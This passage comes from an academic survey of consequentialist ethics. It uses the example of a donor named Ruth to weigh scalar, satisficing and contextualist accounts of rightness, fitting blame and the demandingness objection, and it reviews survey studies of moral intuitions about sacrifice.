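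The scale also has an awkward implication for Ruth. Suppose she can give the bednet charity $30,000, give it nothing, or steal $30,000 from it. Leaving aside her own gains and losses and any side effects, the gift prevents 5.45 deaths and the theft leads to 5.45 more. Giving nothing is then as far from the gift as it is from the theft, but most people would say that theft is far worse than keeping one's salary. Sinhababu uses our ordinary judgments about Betsy to argue for graded rightness, so a consequentialist who follows him has to explain why we shouldn't trust our ordinary judgments about Ruth.

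### Somewhat right and somewhat wrong

Someone who thinks that every act is either right or wrong can still agree that murder is more wrong than speeding. Both acts are entirely wrong, just as two quiz answers can both be wrong when one is closer to the truth. In *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), Peterson makes the stranger claim that some acts are partly right and partly wrong. He distinguishes this from Thomas Hurka's view that acts can be "more seriously wrong" or "more importantly right" depending on how much is at stake. Hurka's second phrase looks like a counterexample to McElwee's point, since saving a life does seem more importantly right than returning a library book. McElwee could reply that "importantly" measures how bad it would have been not to do the act.

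On Peterson's view, an act could be somewhat right and somewhat wrong even if a sharp boundary separated such acts from the entirely right and the entirely wrong. This differs from vagueness, which he illustrates with Tom Dougherty's example of a noisy party that is clearly acceptable at eight in the evening, clearly wrong at three in the morning and unclear at midnight.

Peterson's main reason for thinking that acts can be right by degrees is that moral considerations conflict. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man has to choose between joining the French resistance and looking after his mother. If we say that one choice is simply right, we ignore the strong reasons against it. Peterson also found in surveys that many people describe acts as right to some degree and wrong to some degree. He hopes that such verdicts could soften disputes about abortion and other divisive questions.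 But someone who believes in yes-or-no rightness can include everything Peterson wants the verdict to reflect by saying that the young man may join the resistance but has a strong reason to stay.

Peterson also thinks the yes-or-no view makes moral verdicts jump too abruptly as the facts change. *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism*, a 2016 reply to his earlier work, defends the yes-or-no view against this charge of "deontic leaps".

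In the theory he defended before this book, acts are right by degrees when no act is best in every morally relevant respect. He imagines three ways of distributing well-being between Alice and Bob. The first gives them 99 and 1, the second 50 and 49, and the third nothing. The first has the highest total, and the third is perfectly equal. The second is nearly best in both respects, so it might be right to degree 0.99, while the other two are each right to about 0.5. This implies that leaving both people with nothing is about half right, which is hard to believe.

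This theory does not reduce the demands on Ruth. If well-being and equality are the two things that matter, her $30,000 gift is the best of her four options on both counts, because it does the most good and goes to people far poorer than she is. The two considerations don't conflict, so the gift is entirely right. Rightness comes in degrees in her case only if her own interests count as a separate source of reasons, as they do in the later book. Peterson holds there that moral reasons to give to charity can conflict with self-interested reasons to save for retirement, and that neither kind always outweighs the other.

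If Ruth should then do whatever is most right, she may still have to make the large gift, as Tanyi argued. Peterson proposes instead that people choose at random, with probabilities that match the degrees of rightness. Suppose Ruth is choosing between giving 50%, which is right to degree 0.6, and giving 10%, which is right to degree 0.4. She would give $30,000 in about six years out of ten and $6,000 in the others, an average of $20,400 a year, or about a third of her income. That is less than a maximizer would ask of her, but it is still demanding. The rule also has odd results in emergencies. If saving a drowning child is right only to degree 0.99 because it involves some minor wrong, the rule would have the rescuer leave the child to drown one time in a hundred.

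### Three questions about one gift

Chappell keeps a yes-or-no line but gives it less to do. He thinks that philosophers have argued about where to draw it without first asking what it is supposed to mark. He combines the three main forms of consequentialism by treating them as answers to different questions:

- How strong are Ruth's moral reasons for each gift? Their strength depends on how much good the gift would do, as the scalar view holds.
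- What does she have most reason to do? The act that does the most good, as maximizers hold.
- What is she obliged to do? Only something good enough, as satisficers hold.

He uses "obliged" to mean required by minimal decency. If Ruth falls short of that, she deserves blame, in the sense that blaming her is fitting. He argues that whether blame is fitting is a separate question from whether it is useful, just as whether the evidence supports a belief is separate from whether the belief is useful to hold. Consequentialists can accept this without changing their view of which acts are best. Chappell (2024), in *Consequentialism*, calls the resulting position Fitting Consequentialism.

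If we assume for illustration that 10% is just enough to be decent, and use only Ruth's original four options, his combined view looks like this:

| Ruth gives | Deaths prevented | Is it what she has most reason to do? | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No | Wrong, and deserves blame |
| 1% | 0.11 | No | Wrong, and deserves almost as much blame |
| 10% | 1.09 | No | Permissible |
| 50% | 5.45 | Yes | Permissible and supererogatory |

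On this account, maximizers are wrong only in adding that the best act is obligatory. Chappell asks us to imagine getting upset over a lost penny in Utopia.

He doesn't claim that this makes morality easy to live up to. He encourages consequentialists to hold that the best act is what a person has most reason to do, all things considered, so Case's complaint that Ruth has most reason to make very large sacrifices fully applies to his view. The only difference for Ruth is that blame and guilt are no longer fitting. He says there is no authoritative answer to how high she should aim between the decent minimum and the best.

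Kagan's question also applies here. If Ruth may let a child die to keep $5,500, why may she not kill someone for the same amount? Chappell answers that a killer is normally vividly aware of her victim, while people rarely think of the children who need bednets. Ignoring a need that is right in front of you shows less concern for others than ignoring one you seldom think about, so it deserves more blame. This also explains why walking past the child drowning in the pond seems so much worse than not donating.

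But the explanation seems harder on the people who take the problem most seriously. Someone who works out what fraction of a life the money for each dinner could have saved is very aware of the need. If awareness increases blame, he deserves more blame for his dinner than a neighbour who has never heard of bednets.

### A limit on effort

Chappell still needs to say how much minimal decency requires. Gustafsson, in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better* (2016), argued that how wrong an act is depends both on how much better the alternatives are and on how difficult it is to choose them. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), uses difficulty to limit what is required. He says how much effort is enough, whereas ordinary satisficers say how much good is enough. By effort he means willpower, such as the willpower it takes to get yourself to the gym,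 rather than the physical exertion of lifting the weights.

He argues that the willpower an act requires is a better measure of how demanding it is than its cost. Suppose you could save many lives by sending part of your savings to charity, but have never considered doing anything like it. Now suppose that you scheduled the same payment while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in your dreams, and only have to leave it in place. The cost is the same, but the second demand is easier to meet. Exercise, by contrast, may make a lazy person better off from the first minute and still feel like a lot to ask.

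Write V(a) for the value of an act's results, as before, W(a) for the willpower it takes, and X for the most willpower that morality can require. An act a is permissible exactly when

V(a) ≥ V(b) for every available act b with W(b) no greater than the larger of X and W(a).

Ruth must do the best she can with X willpower, where X is the amount she must be ready to spend to count as adequately concerned about other people. If she chooses to use more, she must do the best she can with that larger amount. X varies from person to person. A selfish man needs a lot of willpower to treat people decently, so his X is high. If he becomes kinder and needs only a quarter as much, his X falls to a quarter of what it was.

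This avoids the usual objection to satisficing, which is that it lets people prevent good for no reason. As executor of a will, Ruth could block half of a legacy to the bednet charity. Letting all the money through takes no willpower and does more good, so blocking half is wrong, however much good the other half does.

But Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), shows that a similar objection survives. In the collapsing building, you can save one child or two by letting the rubble crush your arms. This is so much to ask that you may walk away, so the limit X is lower than the effort a rescue takes. If the second child has a cold that you would catch, and this makes saving both very slightly harder, the formula permits you to save one child and leave the other to die. This is because it compares saving one child only with acts that take no more willpower, and saving both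 takes a little more. Slater constructs similar cases in which the slightly easier option is murder.

Chappell had said that doing only a little good should never be permissible when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. To guarantee this, we could require people to choose the best of the options that take roughly the same effort. Slater imagines a donor who finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard, but £100 noticeably harder. Giving £50 saves one child, each further penny adds a tiny benefit, and giving £100 saves two children. Under this rule, giving £50 is wrong but giving £99 is permissible, although one more pound would save a second child.

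Another proposed fix forbids passing up a significantly better option that takes similar effort. If saving one more life always counts as significant, and a few more dollars will always save one, then a generous donor has to keep raising her gift until she gives nearly as much as Singer requires, while someone who does the bare minimum does nothing wrong.

A better response might be to give up the formula and keep the idea behind it. Chappell thinks of permissible acts as those that a fully informed, competent person with adequate concern for others might choose. Nobody like that would leave a child under the rubble to avoid a cold, so we can condemn the act without measuring anyone's willpower. The drawback is that the line between permissible and wrong acts, which the formula was meant to draw, then depends entirely on what counts as "adequate".

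The formula has another problem with demandingness. Ruth's choir takes effort, and she could almost always do more good by putting the same effort into something else. Chappell calls this the most serious objection to his view. His tentative answer is that giving up every personal project for life would take far more willpower than skipping one rehearsal. He accepts that anyone who finds it just as easy to direct every effort to moral ends ought to do so. His view therefore lets Ruth keep the choir only because she would find it hard to give up. That would not have satisfied Williams, who complained that utilitarians must regard their own projects impartially.

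### A line drawn by blame

The idea of fitting blame offers an answer to Norcross's question of why a fuzzy threshold should lie around 10% and not 30%. People deserve blame for giving a pittance but not for giving half their income. The location of the unclear zone in between depends on how much we can reasonably expect of someone in Ruth's position, given what the sacrifice would mean to her and do for others.

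To narrow down how much giving is enough, McElwee simply recommends careful reflection. He suggests considering larger and larger gifts, talking to other people, discounting your own self-interest, vividly picturing what the needy are going through, and asking each time whether the gift would be enough. He doesn't expect the answer to change from "no" to "yes" at a precise point, and would distrust a theory that produced an exact figure. Social practice can matter too. Giving 5% may be skimping in a community where everyone gives 10%, while 7.5% may be enough where most people give far less.

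Chappell adds that blame has a natural dividing point, between blaming someone slightly and not blaming her at all, while the scale of better and worse acts has none except at the very top. Blame can also fade gradually. If the blame Ruth deserves shrinks steadily as her gift grows and reaches zero at 8%, she deserves almost none at 7.9%.

Some will find this backwards, since we usually think people deserve blame because they have done wrong. Chappell replies that blame is the easier idea to grasp and that we can explain wrongness in terms of it.

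A harder problem is that people disagree about blame just as they disagree about duty. A strict follower of Singer could accept Chappell's whole framework and still say that anyone in Ruth's position who makes fewer than nine gifts shows too little concern and deserves blame. Our answer would rest on the conviction that a person who gives a tenth or a quarter of her income doesn't deserve blame. That conviction is very close to premise 2 of the demandingness objection, which says that morality doesn't require such large sacrifices. Fitting blame can explain why premise 2 is true, if it is, but gives the premise little independent support.

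### Smith and Jones at a blurred line

Suppose again that Smith is wavering between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%, but that the threshold for permissible giving is now a blurred zone that ends at about 10%. If crossing into clearly permissible giving mattered in itself, blurring the line would only spread that importance over several steps. A utilitarian would still have to prefer moving Smith from 9% to 10% over moving Jones from 11% to 12%. She has no such preference, so vagueness makes no difference to Norcross's argument.

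Chappell agrees that she should care only about the size of the extra gift, but he denies that the line has to create extra reasons to be real. He thinks it marks what attitudes people deserve. If Smith stops at 9%, he may deserve a little blame, and this can matter to Smith even if it doesn't interest a stranger who wants as many bednets as possible. Similarly, a pianist may care whether she deserved her applause even if the promoter cares only about ticket sales.

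This seems a good reply, but it conflicts with many people's view that we should be especially concerned to prevent wrongdoing. Chappell rejects the idea of acts that simply mustn't be done partly because it seems to imply such a concern. If Ruth's brother could persuade her to give 10% instead of 1%, he would have a strong reason to do so, because it would prevent about one more death. On Chappell's view, the fact that she would stop acting wrongly would give him no further reason, except perhaps to spare her some guilt.

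## 2020 to 2025: demands, blame and the meaning of "right"

Chappell and McElwee keep the line between right and wrong and explain it by blame, while Norcross keeps only the words "right" and "wrong". His 2020 book, *Morality by Degrees*, restates the arguments he had published by 2006 and adds a short statement of consequentialists' basic beliefs and an account of what people mean when they call an act "right".

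Norcross calls the statement core consequentialism. It holds that an act is morally better or worse than its alternatives to the extent that the world containing it is better or worse overall than the worlds containing them. The moral reason to choose the act is stronger or weaker to the same extent. Replying to critics in 2025, he stresses that this holds "entirely", meaning that nothing except the comparison of worlds affects how good an act is or how much moral reason there is to do it. So Ruth's $30,000 gift is better than her $6,000 gift by the 4.36 extra deaths it prevents, less whatever she loses by living on $24,000 less. Core consequentialism includes no claim about which gift she has to make.

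Norcross adds no rule that sorts acts into right and wrong. But people will still say that Ruth did the right thing, and he has to explain whether such statements are ever true.

One possible answer is that they never do, a view Norcross (2008) calls eliminativism in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility*. If it is correct, everyone who has ever called an act wrong was mistaken, just as every claim about what God loves is mistaken if there is no God. Norcross does not find this especially implausible. He points out that no act would be permissible either, and that moral reasons would still count heavily against torturing a child.

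Norcross prefers to explore an account that lets ordinary moral claims be true. On this account, an act is right if it is "at least as good as the appropriate alternative", and which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation in which people discuss the act. He treats harm in a similar way. Nojoumian (2024), in *Alastair Norcross, Morality by Degrees*, gives the example of an angry man who usually beats people badly but this time hits his victim only lightly. He would have hurt her more if he had not held back, but he still harmed her, because in most conversations the appropriate alternative is not hitting her at all.

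### One sentence in two conversations

Suppose Ruth has given her $6,000 for the year. Her sister and her accountant are going through her tax return, and both assume that nobody could reasonably expect more than a tenth from someone on her salary. The sister says, "She need not give more." That evening, a seminar of convinced maximizers discusses the same tax return, and a visitor says, "She need not give more."

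Saying that Ruth need not give more means that her present gift is right, in the sense of permissible. On Norcross's account, we therefore compare it with whichever alternative is appropriate in the conversation.

| | Sister and accountant | Seminar of maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alternative | Giving 10% | Giving 50% |
| Is Ruth's gift at least as good? | Yes, it is that alternative | No, it prevents 4.36 fewer deaths |
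| "She need not give more" | True | False |
| "Giving 50% would be much better" | True | True |

The sister and the maximizers do not contradict each other. Norcross compares their case to that of a politician who wants to bring back public executions for theft and tells two audiences, "My proposal is popular." If the first audience cheers and the second gasps, her statement is true the first time and false the second, although her proposal has not changed. "Here" similarly refers to a different place depending on where the speaker stands. Norcross (2005) had already concluded in *Contextualism for consequentialists* that rightness cannot be a property of acts, just as "hereness" cannot be a property of places.

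If "right" works like "tall", as Sinhababu thinks, people can truthfully say much the same things about Ruth as they can on Norcross's view. But Sinhababu thinks that acts really are more or less right, whereas Norcross thinks that "right" refers to many different properties, none of which is rightness itself.

On this view, agreeing on a verdict in advance does not always make it true. Norcross imagines a control panel with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Each button causes a victim pain at the level of its number, and if nobody presses a button the victim suffers at level 100. Pressing 99 is slightly better than doing nothing, but pressing 0 is just as easy, and Norcross finds it very hard to imagine a conversation in which 0 is not the appropriate alternative. Where helping involves risk, difficulty or sacrifice, he expects most conversations to set a lower standard.

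He also thinks that people can improve the standards they use. Suppose two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed selfishness, sit beside a pond discussing *Atlas Shrugged* while several children drown. If one of them says that it is permissible to carry on talking, that may be true by the standard of their conversation. But it is true in every conversation that saving the children would be much better. It would also be much better if the two were inclined to call their own behaviour wrong.

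On this account, Ruth's sister can truthfully tell her that she has done enough. But this is little comfort if Ruth is wondering which standard to hold herself to, because her sister and the seminar each assume one. Norcross can say which standard would have the best results if people used it, but he can't say that either is the correct measure of what she owes.

### Are the two views the same?

In a review of the book, Chappell finds it hard to say what Norcross and the maximizers disagree about. Both think that the best act is the one that does the most good, and that there is most moral reason to do it. Norcross treats the best act as an ideal to aspire to, not a standard that people must meet, perhaps to avoid censure. But Chappell thinks no sensible maximizer would censure people merely for falling short of perfection. He suspects that the two views differ only in wording. He prefers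 Norcross's wording because it makes clear that there is no special reason to do the very best beyond the extra good it does.

If Chappell is right, it matters very little to Ruth which view she accepts. A maximizer tells her that she must give $30,000, and Norcross tells her that giving $30,000 would be best. If "must" implies neither an extra reason nor any blame, they have told her the same thing, and dropping the word doesn't lighten her burden. Case reached a similar conclusion by asking what people have most reason to do.

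Norcross's 2025 paper replies to four other critics, but one passage bears on Chappell's suggestion. Norcross says that maximizers and satisficers have rival theories of a single property, rightness, which both take to have basic moral significance. He denies that any such property exists. He therefore disagrees with maximizers who think it matters in itself whether an act is right, but not much with Chappell's sensible maximizer, who attaches no special significance to rightness.

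Chappell has a separate objection to the account of "right". Someone who defines "God" as love can say many true things about God, but none that will interest a theologian. He thinks the same problem arises for moral words, because we care about them for what follows from applying them. If people who harm us deserve our resentment, and whether an act was harmful depends partly on the conversation, then whether resentment is deserved could depend on who is talking.

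Instead, he suggests applying his own standard of minimal decency no matter who is speaking. "Ruth has done enough" would then be true in both the kitchen and the seminar, or false in both. But this requires a fixed threshold of decency, which Norcross thinks consequentialists can't supply.

### The missing "must"

McElwee thinks the scalar view leaves out the "must" of obligation, and that this matters more than the loss of a word. He calls this the force objection. He explains the "must" by the feelings that go with it, such as the inner barrier someone feels when they think of walking past the drowning child.

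We can't determine from a ranking of acts whether guilt or blame is deserved. Someone could know exactly how much good each of Ruth's possible gifts would do and still not know whether she should feel guilty about the one she made.

McElwee gives three reasons to doubt a reply that consequentialists might make, that feelings like guilt and blame are relics of common-sense morality and we would be better off without them. Blame and guilt restrain people from harming each other, so losing them would probably have bad results. It is also doubtful that people could stop having them. And sometimes they are the fitting response. People-traffickers deserve outrage, whether or not it does any good.

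He also argues that Norcross himself relies on the idea of a fitting attitude. Norcross says we should care about how good or bad the world is, but he also says consequentialists should judge everything, including character traits, by its results. Suppose caring about the state of the world makes one man so anxious that he does less good. Judged by its results, his caring is bad, so it seems he should not care. Yet the suffering in the world surely still merits his concern.

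Norcross could avoid this by accepting that concern can be fitting whatever its results, but then it is hard to see why blame can't be fitting in the same way. McElwee adds that Norcross doesn't judge reasons for belief by the results of believing. We don't think a belief is supported by the evidence just because it is comforting.

Norcross addresses fitting blame in his reply to Mason, who raises the same issue. Norcross admits that he should say more about it, but still denies that it bears directly on how good or bad an act is. He distrusts the gut feelings that drive our judgments about who deserves blame, because religions, rulers and corporations have so much influence over them. In building a theory he tries to rely only on very general judgments, such as that pain is bad. He then sketches how a consequentialist could make room for blame without treating it as fundamental:

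1. Pick out the character traits that conflict most with consequentialism, such as a desire to increase suffering, callous indifference to it, or a tendency to give vastly unequal consideration to different beings' interests. Call these traits blameworthy.
2. Extend the word to acts that typically come from such traits.
3. Defend the practice of calling these acts "wrong", and of demanding that people not do them, by showing that it has better results than other practices.

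Norcross's account explains why we should condemn people-traffickers, and it gives demands a place in everyday life. But McElwee believes traffickers would deserve outrage even if condemning them did no good, and the account doesn't explain why they would. Norcross also doesn't explain why results should determine which feelings are appropriate when they don't determine which beliefs are appropriate.

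The first step of the sketch seems to make Ruth blameworthy, even though she gives a tenth of her income, if she refuses to make a second gift of $5,500 simply because she would rather have the money. On the invented figures used to test Singer's principles, she would be counting her own interests at least 250 times as heavily as a child's, which looks like vastly unequal consideration.

Norcross can excuse her at the third step, because a society that condemned people who give 10% would probably raise less money. But that is only a reason for the rest of us not to blame her, and it doesn't show that she has done enough.

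### The adult patient and the sick child

Mason agrees with Norcross that it would be arbitrary to call the second-best act wrong when it is only slightly worse than the best, but she rejects his further claim that morality makes no demands. She suggests that morality, on Norcross's view, is like a doctor who never tells patients what to do. The doctor explains that an operation to remove a tumour has a 90% long-term survival rate and that without it the patient will almost certainly die within a year, then says that the decision is up to the patient.

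This is a sensible way to treat an adult, who has authority over her own life. But suppose the patient is an unconscious child who will almost certainly live with an operation and almost certainly die without it. If the parents refuse, the doctor will overrule them, as the law allows. Mason thinks the law allows this because saving the child is the right thing to do. The reasons favour the operation for the adult but require it for the child.

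Mason compares a moral demand to a law. Laws come with a system of enforcement, and in a similar way, blame or punishment is fitting for people who ignore a moral demand. If no moral reasons were demands, she argues, we could only shrug at people who ignored them, as we shrug at someone who eats cornflakes instead of a gourmet meal.

Demands can still come in degrees. A parent who says "you must do your homework tonight" means it, but "you must not accept friend requests from strangers" is a stronger demand. Blame can also come in degrees. If you help a struggling old person most of the way across a road and leave him to walk the last few yards alone, it would be absurd to call this wrong. But if you helped less and less, at some point you would deserve blame instead of praise, with a grey area in between.

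She also thinks that many consequentialists have already lost sight of demands, and illustrates this with a case of Frank Jackson's. A doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. One will relieve her patient's symptoms without curing him. Of the other two, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which. If the right act is whatever in fact has the best results, then it is right to prescribe the drug that would cure him. But nobody thinks the doctor ought to gamble. So "right" in this sense means little more than "best", and Norcross gives up very little by dropping it. Mason wants to keep a kind of wrongness that depends on the intentions of the person who acts.

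Norcross replies that the reasons to save the child are immensely stronger than the reasons to let her parents refuse, and asks whether there is anything more to explain. Very strong reasons can feel insistent, and Mason may be describing that feeling when she says that some reasons command. He denies that his view leaves us unable to censure bad choices, since calling a choice vastly morally inferior to another already censures it. He adds that societies probably do better when they blame people for some failures and not for others.

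The strength of the reasons alone can't explain the contrast between Mason's two patients. The adult who refuses the operation will die too, and for a consequentialist the reasons for having it are about as strong as in the child's case. Norcross seems to see this, because he adds that we have comparatively strong reasons to encourage people to think differently about choices adults make for themselves and choices they make for children. This explains well why the law should treat the two cases differently. Mason could still say that it explains only why it is useful to treat the parents as bound to accept the operation, not why they are bound.

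Norcross ends by conceding that he may be talking about demands after all, in Mason's sense, as long as the notion of blame involved goes no further than his own sketch. This weakens his reply to the demandingness objection, which the scalar view escaped because it made no demands (the book's subtitle is *Reasons without Demands*). If a demand is just a very strong moral reason, then Ruth faces a demand to send her next $5,500, since it would save a child's life as surely as an operation does, and the theory would make demands as large as Singer's.

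Mason's own view is less demanding for Ruth. If demands weaken as people do more, Ruth could face a strong demand to give the first $600, a weaker one to give $6,000, and none to give half her salary. She could then have done enough, meaning that it would not be fitting to blame her for stopping. But Mason calls the account a rough sketch and does not say at what point blame stops being fitting.

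### Advice that names its comparison

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks how a conversation is supposed to settle which alternative is appropriate. Suppose a rescuer has saved seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten, at growing risk to herself. Two people agree on exactly how much better it would have been to save eight, nine or ten. One says she acted well because nobody could expect her to save all ten, while the other says she acted badly because saving ten was an appropriate alternative. Norcross's account gives no rule for deciding whose judgment is true.

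An alternative can't become the appropriate comparison just because someone mentions it. Otherwise a defence lawyer could make his client's crime a good deed by pointing out that the client killed three people when he could have killed five. We also can't appeal to what people normally do, since most people may be selfish. And if we say that the appropriate alternative is the one it would be morally right to consider, our explanation of "right" is circular.

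Norcross first sets aside two other kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about the facts or about what is valuable. For example, one person may think a comforting lie to a dying partner would be better than a painful truth, while another thinks honesty has value in itself. The two people discussing the rescuer agree on both the facts and what is valuable, and Norcross thinks they are applying different standards without realising it.

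He compares them to two people arguing about whether the basketball player LeBron James is tall. One means that James is well above the minimum height expected of professional players. The other disagrees because she has a different minimum in mind or a different idea of what counts as "well above". What the first person meant can be true even if what the second took him to mean is false, and we don't have to settle the question any further.

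This seems right about height, where little depends on the answer. But the two people discussing the rescuer think they have an important disagreement about how much anyone can reasonably expect of her. Telling them that each is correct by his own standard is unlikely to satisfy either. McElwee objects for a similar reason to Norcross's suggestion that a group of committed maximizers could set saving all ten as the standard. He thinks we should judge for ourselves whether morality requires that much, not defer to the group.

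McElwee adds that Norcross, in saying that most conversations take account of difficulty, risk and sacrifice, relies on the same features satisficers use to defend a threshold that is the same in every conversation. McElwee also notes that Norcross offers the same formula for obligatory acts as for permissible ones. Taken literally, it would make a 10% gift and a 50% gift both obligatory for Ruth whenever the standard is 10%. Norcross could fix this by calling an act obligatory only when everything else she could do falls below the standard.

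Sinnott-Armstrong's contrastivism requires us to state what we are comparing an act with. On this view, saving nine people was good compared with saving eight and bad compared with saving ten. Someone who says only that saving nine was good means that it was good compared with the relevant alternatives, and Sinnott-Armstrong suspends judgment about which alternatives, if any, really are relevant.

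He admits that a donor who asks whether to give $1,000 may be disappointed with the advice this yields, which is that she should give $1,000 rather than $100 but should not give $1,000 rather than $10,000. But he thinks such advice is less likely to be mistaken than a plain yes or no. It can also guide people's reactions, since a millionaire who gives $1,000 deserves more criticism than one who gives $10,000 and less than one who gives $100.

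Norcross says he struggles to see how far this differs from his own view. He is happy to say "relevant" instead of "appropriate", and both philosophers think the fundamental moral facts are comparisons. Norcross prefers his own version mainly because he thinks what we communicate to people depends partly on expectations we share with them, not only on what we intend to convey.

Norcross and Sinnott-Armstrong would answer differently if Ruth asked whether she had done enough. Norcross could say yes, if the standard he and Ruth shared was 10%. Sinnott-Armstrong would tell her that she should give $6,000 rather than $600 and $30,000 rather than $6,000, and would neither assert nor deny that $6,000 was enough. Norcross's "yes" is kinder. But because he offers no general way to find the standard, Ruth would learn little more from it than that she and her adviser expect the same thing.

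### Mistakes and decisive reasons

Kagan, who argued in the 1980s that attempts to limit the demands of morality fail, doubts that Norcross has a stable position. If scalar consequentialists reject every account of rightness, Norcross cannot add his own. If they say only that rightness is not part of the theory's core, a maximizer can agree, add that the right act is the best one, and still use the core to rank wrong acts.

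Norcross replies that his account concerns how people use the word "right", not what rightness is. Maximizers and satisficers disagree about what the property of rightness is, and he thinks there is no such property. This makes his position consistent, but it doesn't affect Kagan's point that maximizers can rank acts just as finely as Norcross can, which Norcross does not dispute.

Kagan also points out that Norcross's account of "right" can be demanding. In the seminar of maximizers, it is true that Ruth is required to give $30,000. If this implication was a good objection to maximizing consequentialism, it should also be a good objection to Norcross's account.

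Norcross does not discuss this, but he could reply that the demandingness objection fails in both conversations. The objection needs two premises, that a theory requires very large sacrifices and that morality does not. In the seminar, "Ruth is required to give $30,000" is true, so the premise about morality is false. When the sister and the accountant are talking, the premise about morality is true, but the premise about the theory is false, because there Norcross's theory does not imply that Ruth is required to give $30,000.

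Norcross's account is ingenious, but it won't satisfy the critic who first raised the objection. She thinks the maximizers in the seminar are mistaken about what Ruth has to do, but on his account she can say only that they are using a different standard.

Kagan's remaining arguments defend the importance of wrongness itself. He finds Norcross's example of Smith and Jones confusing, because if Jones would do more good by giving 12%, a maximizer would never say that he is obliged to give 10%. So he changes the numbers so that Smith would do the most good by giving 10% and Jones by giving 15%, and a satisficer would also require those amounts. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%, and the extra 1% would do the same amount of good in each case. If you persuade Smith to give more, he does the right thing, but if you persuade Jones, neither of them does, because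 Jones still falls short of 15%.

Kagan agrees that a consequentialist has no reason to prefer persuading Smith. Like Chappell, he thinks the line still matters to Smith. His reason is that Smith makes a mistake if he gives less than 10%. Kagan says that calling an act wrong means that morality rejects it as an error, not just that something else would have been better, and a ranking can't show where errors begin.

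Norcross had tried to answer this worry in the book with an example in which both decisions are your own, and he repeats it in his reply. You are a maximizing utilitarian with a hangover, and you remember that you had two decisions to make yesterday. In one, you were inclined to do A but were considering B, which was better by 10 hedons, or units of pleasure, and was the best act available. In the other, you were inclined to do C but were considering D, which was better by 11, and you had firmly ruled out an even better option, E. A friend talked you into either B or D, but you can't remember which.

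Norcross says you should clearly hope it was D, even though that means you did nothing right all day, and even if D was better than C by only 10.01. So the difference between right and wrong matters no more to you in your own case than in the cases of Smith and Jones.

A maximizer can accept this and still believe that some choices are mistakes. If E was 5 hedons better than D, we can work out how far you fell short of the best in each case.

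| What you did | Gain over A and C | Right acts | Wrong acts | Total shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 |
| A and D | 11 | 0 | 2 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Two wrong acts that together lose 15 hedons are preferable to a single wrong act that loses 16. A chess player would prefer two small slips to one blunder that loses the game, but she would still count the slips as mistakes. The hangover example therefore shows that we should not try to minimise the number of wrong acts, but not that no acts are wrong. Norcross can still ask what we learn by calling a shortfall of 5 hedons a mistake, once we know how large it is and what we could have done instead.

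Kagan answers that when we learn an act is required, we learn that the moral reasons in favour of it are decisive, and settle how someone who "perfectly conforms to morality" would act. The requirement is not itself a further reason to do the act. Norcross asks what perfect conformity means. It could mean acting on the strongest balance of moral reasons, but then only the best act conforms, and he can repeat his arguments against giving the best act a special status. Kagan has not said what else it could mean.

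Norcross is right that the phrase does not settle the matter, but the dispute is now fairly small. He agrees that someone who always acted on the strongest moral reasons would choose the best act, and he calls that act an ideal. He denies only that Ruth, by falling short of the ideal, fails to do something she had to do. Kagan thinks there is a fact about whether she does, but he does not think his arguments establish what it is. A maximizer will say Ruth makes a mistake if she gives less than $30,000, while a satisficer may say that giving $6,000 is enough to avoid one. Kagan says that choosing between such views takes further argument.

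## What studies show about demands, degrees and giving

Kagan and Norcross disagree about whether morality contains a line between right and wrong. Whether people act better when they believe in such a line is a separate question, which Norcross leaves to empirical research.

Ruth might hear "Give 10% and you have done enough" or "The more you give, the better." An experiment could show which message raises more money or makes donors less miserable, but not which is true, since a false message may raise more money. Surveys of moral opinion bear more directly on which is true, but only if widely shared intuitions are evidence about morality.

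### Do people reject demanding requirements?

The demandingness objection relies on a shared conviction that morality does not require huge sacrifices. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, tested whether people have this conviction. They gave 143 students and staff at a German university a story in which the act with the best results conflicted with the reader's own interests. In one story, you have inherited a large sum and can either buy a house or help a charity stop the spread of deadly diseases. In the harder versions, you have longed for the house since childhood, or owning it would make you financially secure in old age, or both.

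Participants said what they would do, what they had most reason to do overall, and what morality demanded. The more they had to give up, the more often they favoured their own interests. But even when the sacrifice was greatest, on average fewer than half thought they had more reason to favour themselves. The highest figure for any story was 63%, for the one about an inheritance. Only about a quarter thought both that they had more reason to favour themselves and that morality did not demand the sacrifice.

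In a follow-up study, Tanyi and Bruder presented eight stories to 1,001 people chosen to match the German adult population in gender, age and education. They dropped two stories because hardly anyone sided with self-interest in them. In the hardest versions of the other six, under 55% saw more reason to favour themselves, and under 29% also denied that morality demanded the sacrifice. People with less schooling sided with self-interest slightly more often, 45% of the time, compared with 40% for everyone else. Tanyi and Bruder note that other research on moral intuitions has found agreement of around 90%, and conclude that there is reason to doubt that the conviction is widespread.

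Their questions may have missed it, however. Participants had to say which of the two acts morality demanded and could not answer "neither". Someone who thinks giving away the inheritance would be admirable but optional would probably have picked the donation, and the researchers would have counted her as believing that morality demands it. The stories also involve only one sacrifice, whereas Singer's principle requires Ruth to make another gift after each one.

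The results fit Case's distinction between what morality requires and what people have most reason to do. In the hardest versions, nearly half of the people who saw more reason to favour themselves still said that morality demanded the sacrifice.

Bruder and Tanyi found a similar gap when money was at stake. They asked 357 people to divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. To make giving harder, they had some participants list three things they could buy with the money, and led some to believe they had earned it by estimating the number of dots in pictures. On average, participants thought morality allowed them to keep about €26. Those who had done both tasks thought it reasonable to keep just under €60, and said they would keep €67.50.

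If people already believe that morality requires far more than they give, telling them so again may not raise much money. Lowering the requirement to 10% might relieve their guilt, but the experiment does not show whether they would then give more. Participants were also dividing money they did not yet have, which is easier than giving away a tenth of a salary.

### Arguments, stories and the word "obligated"

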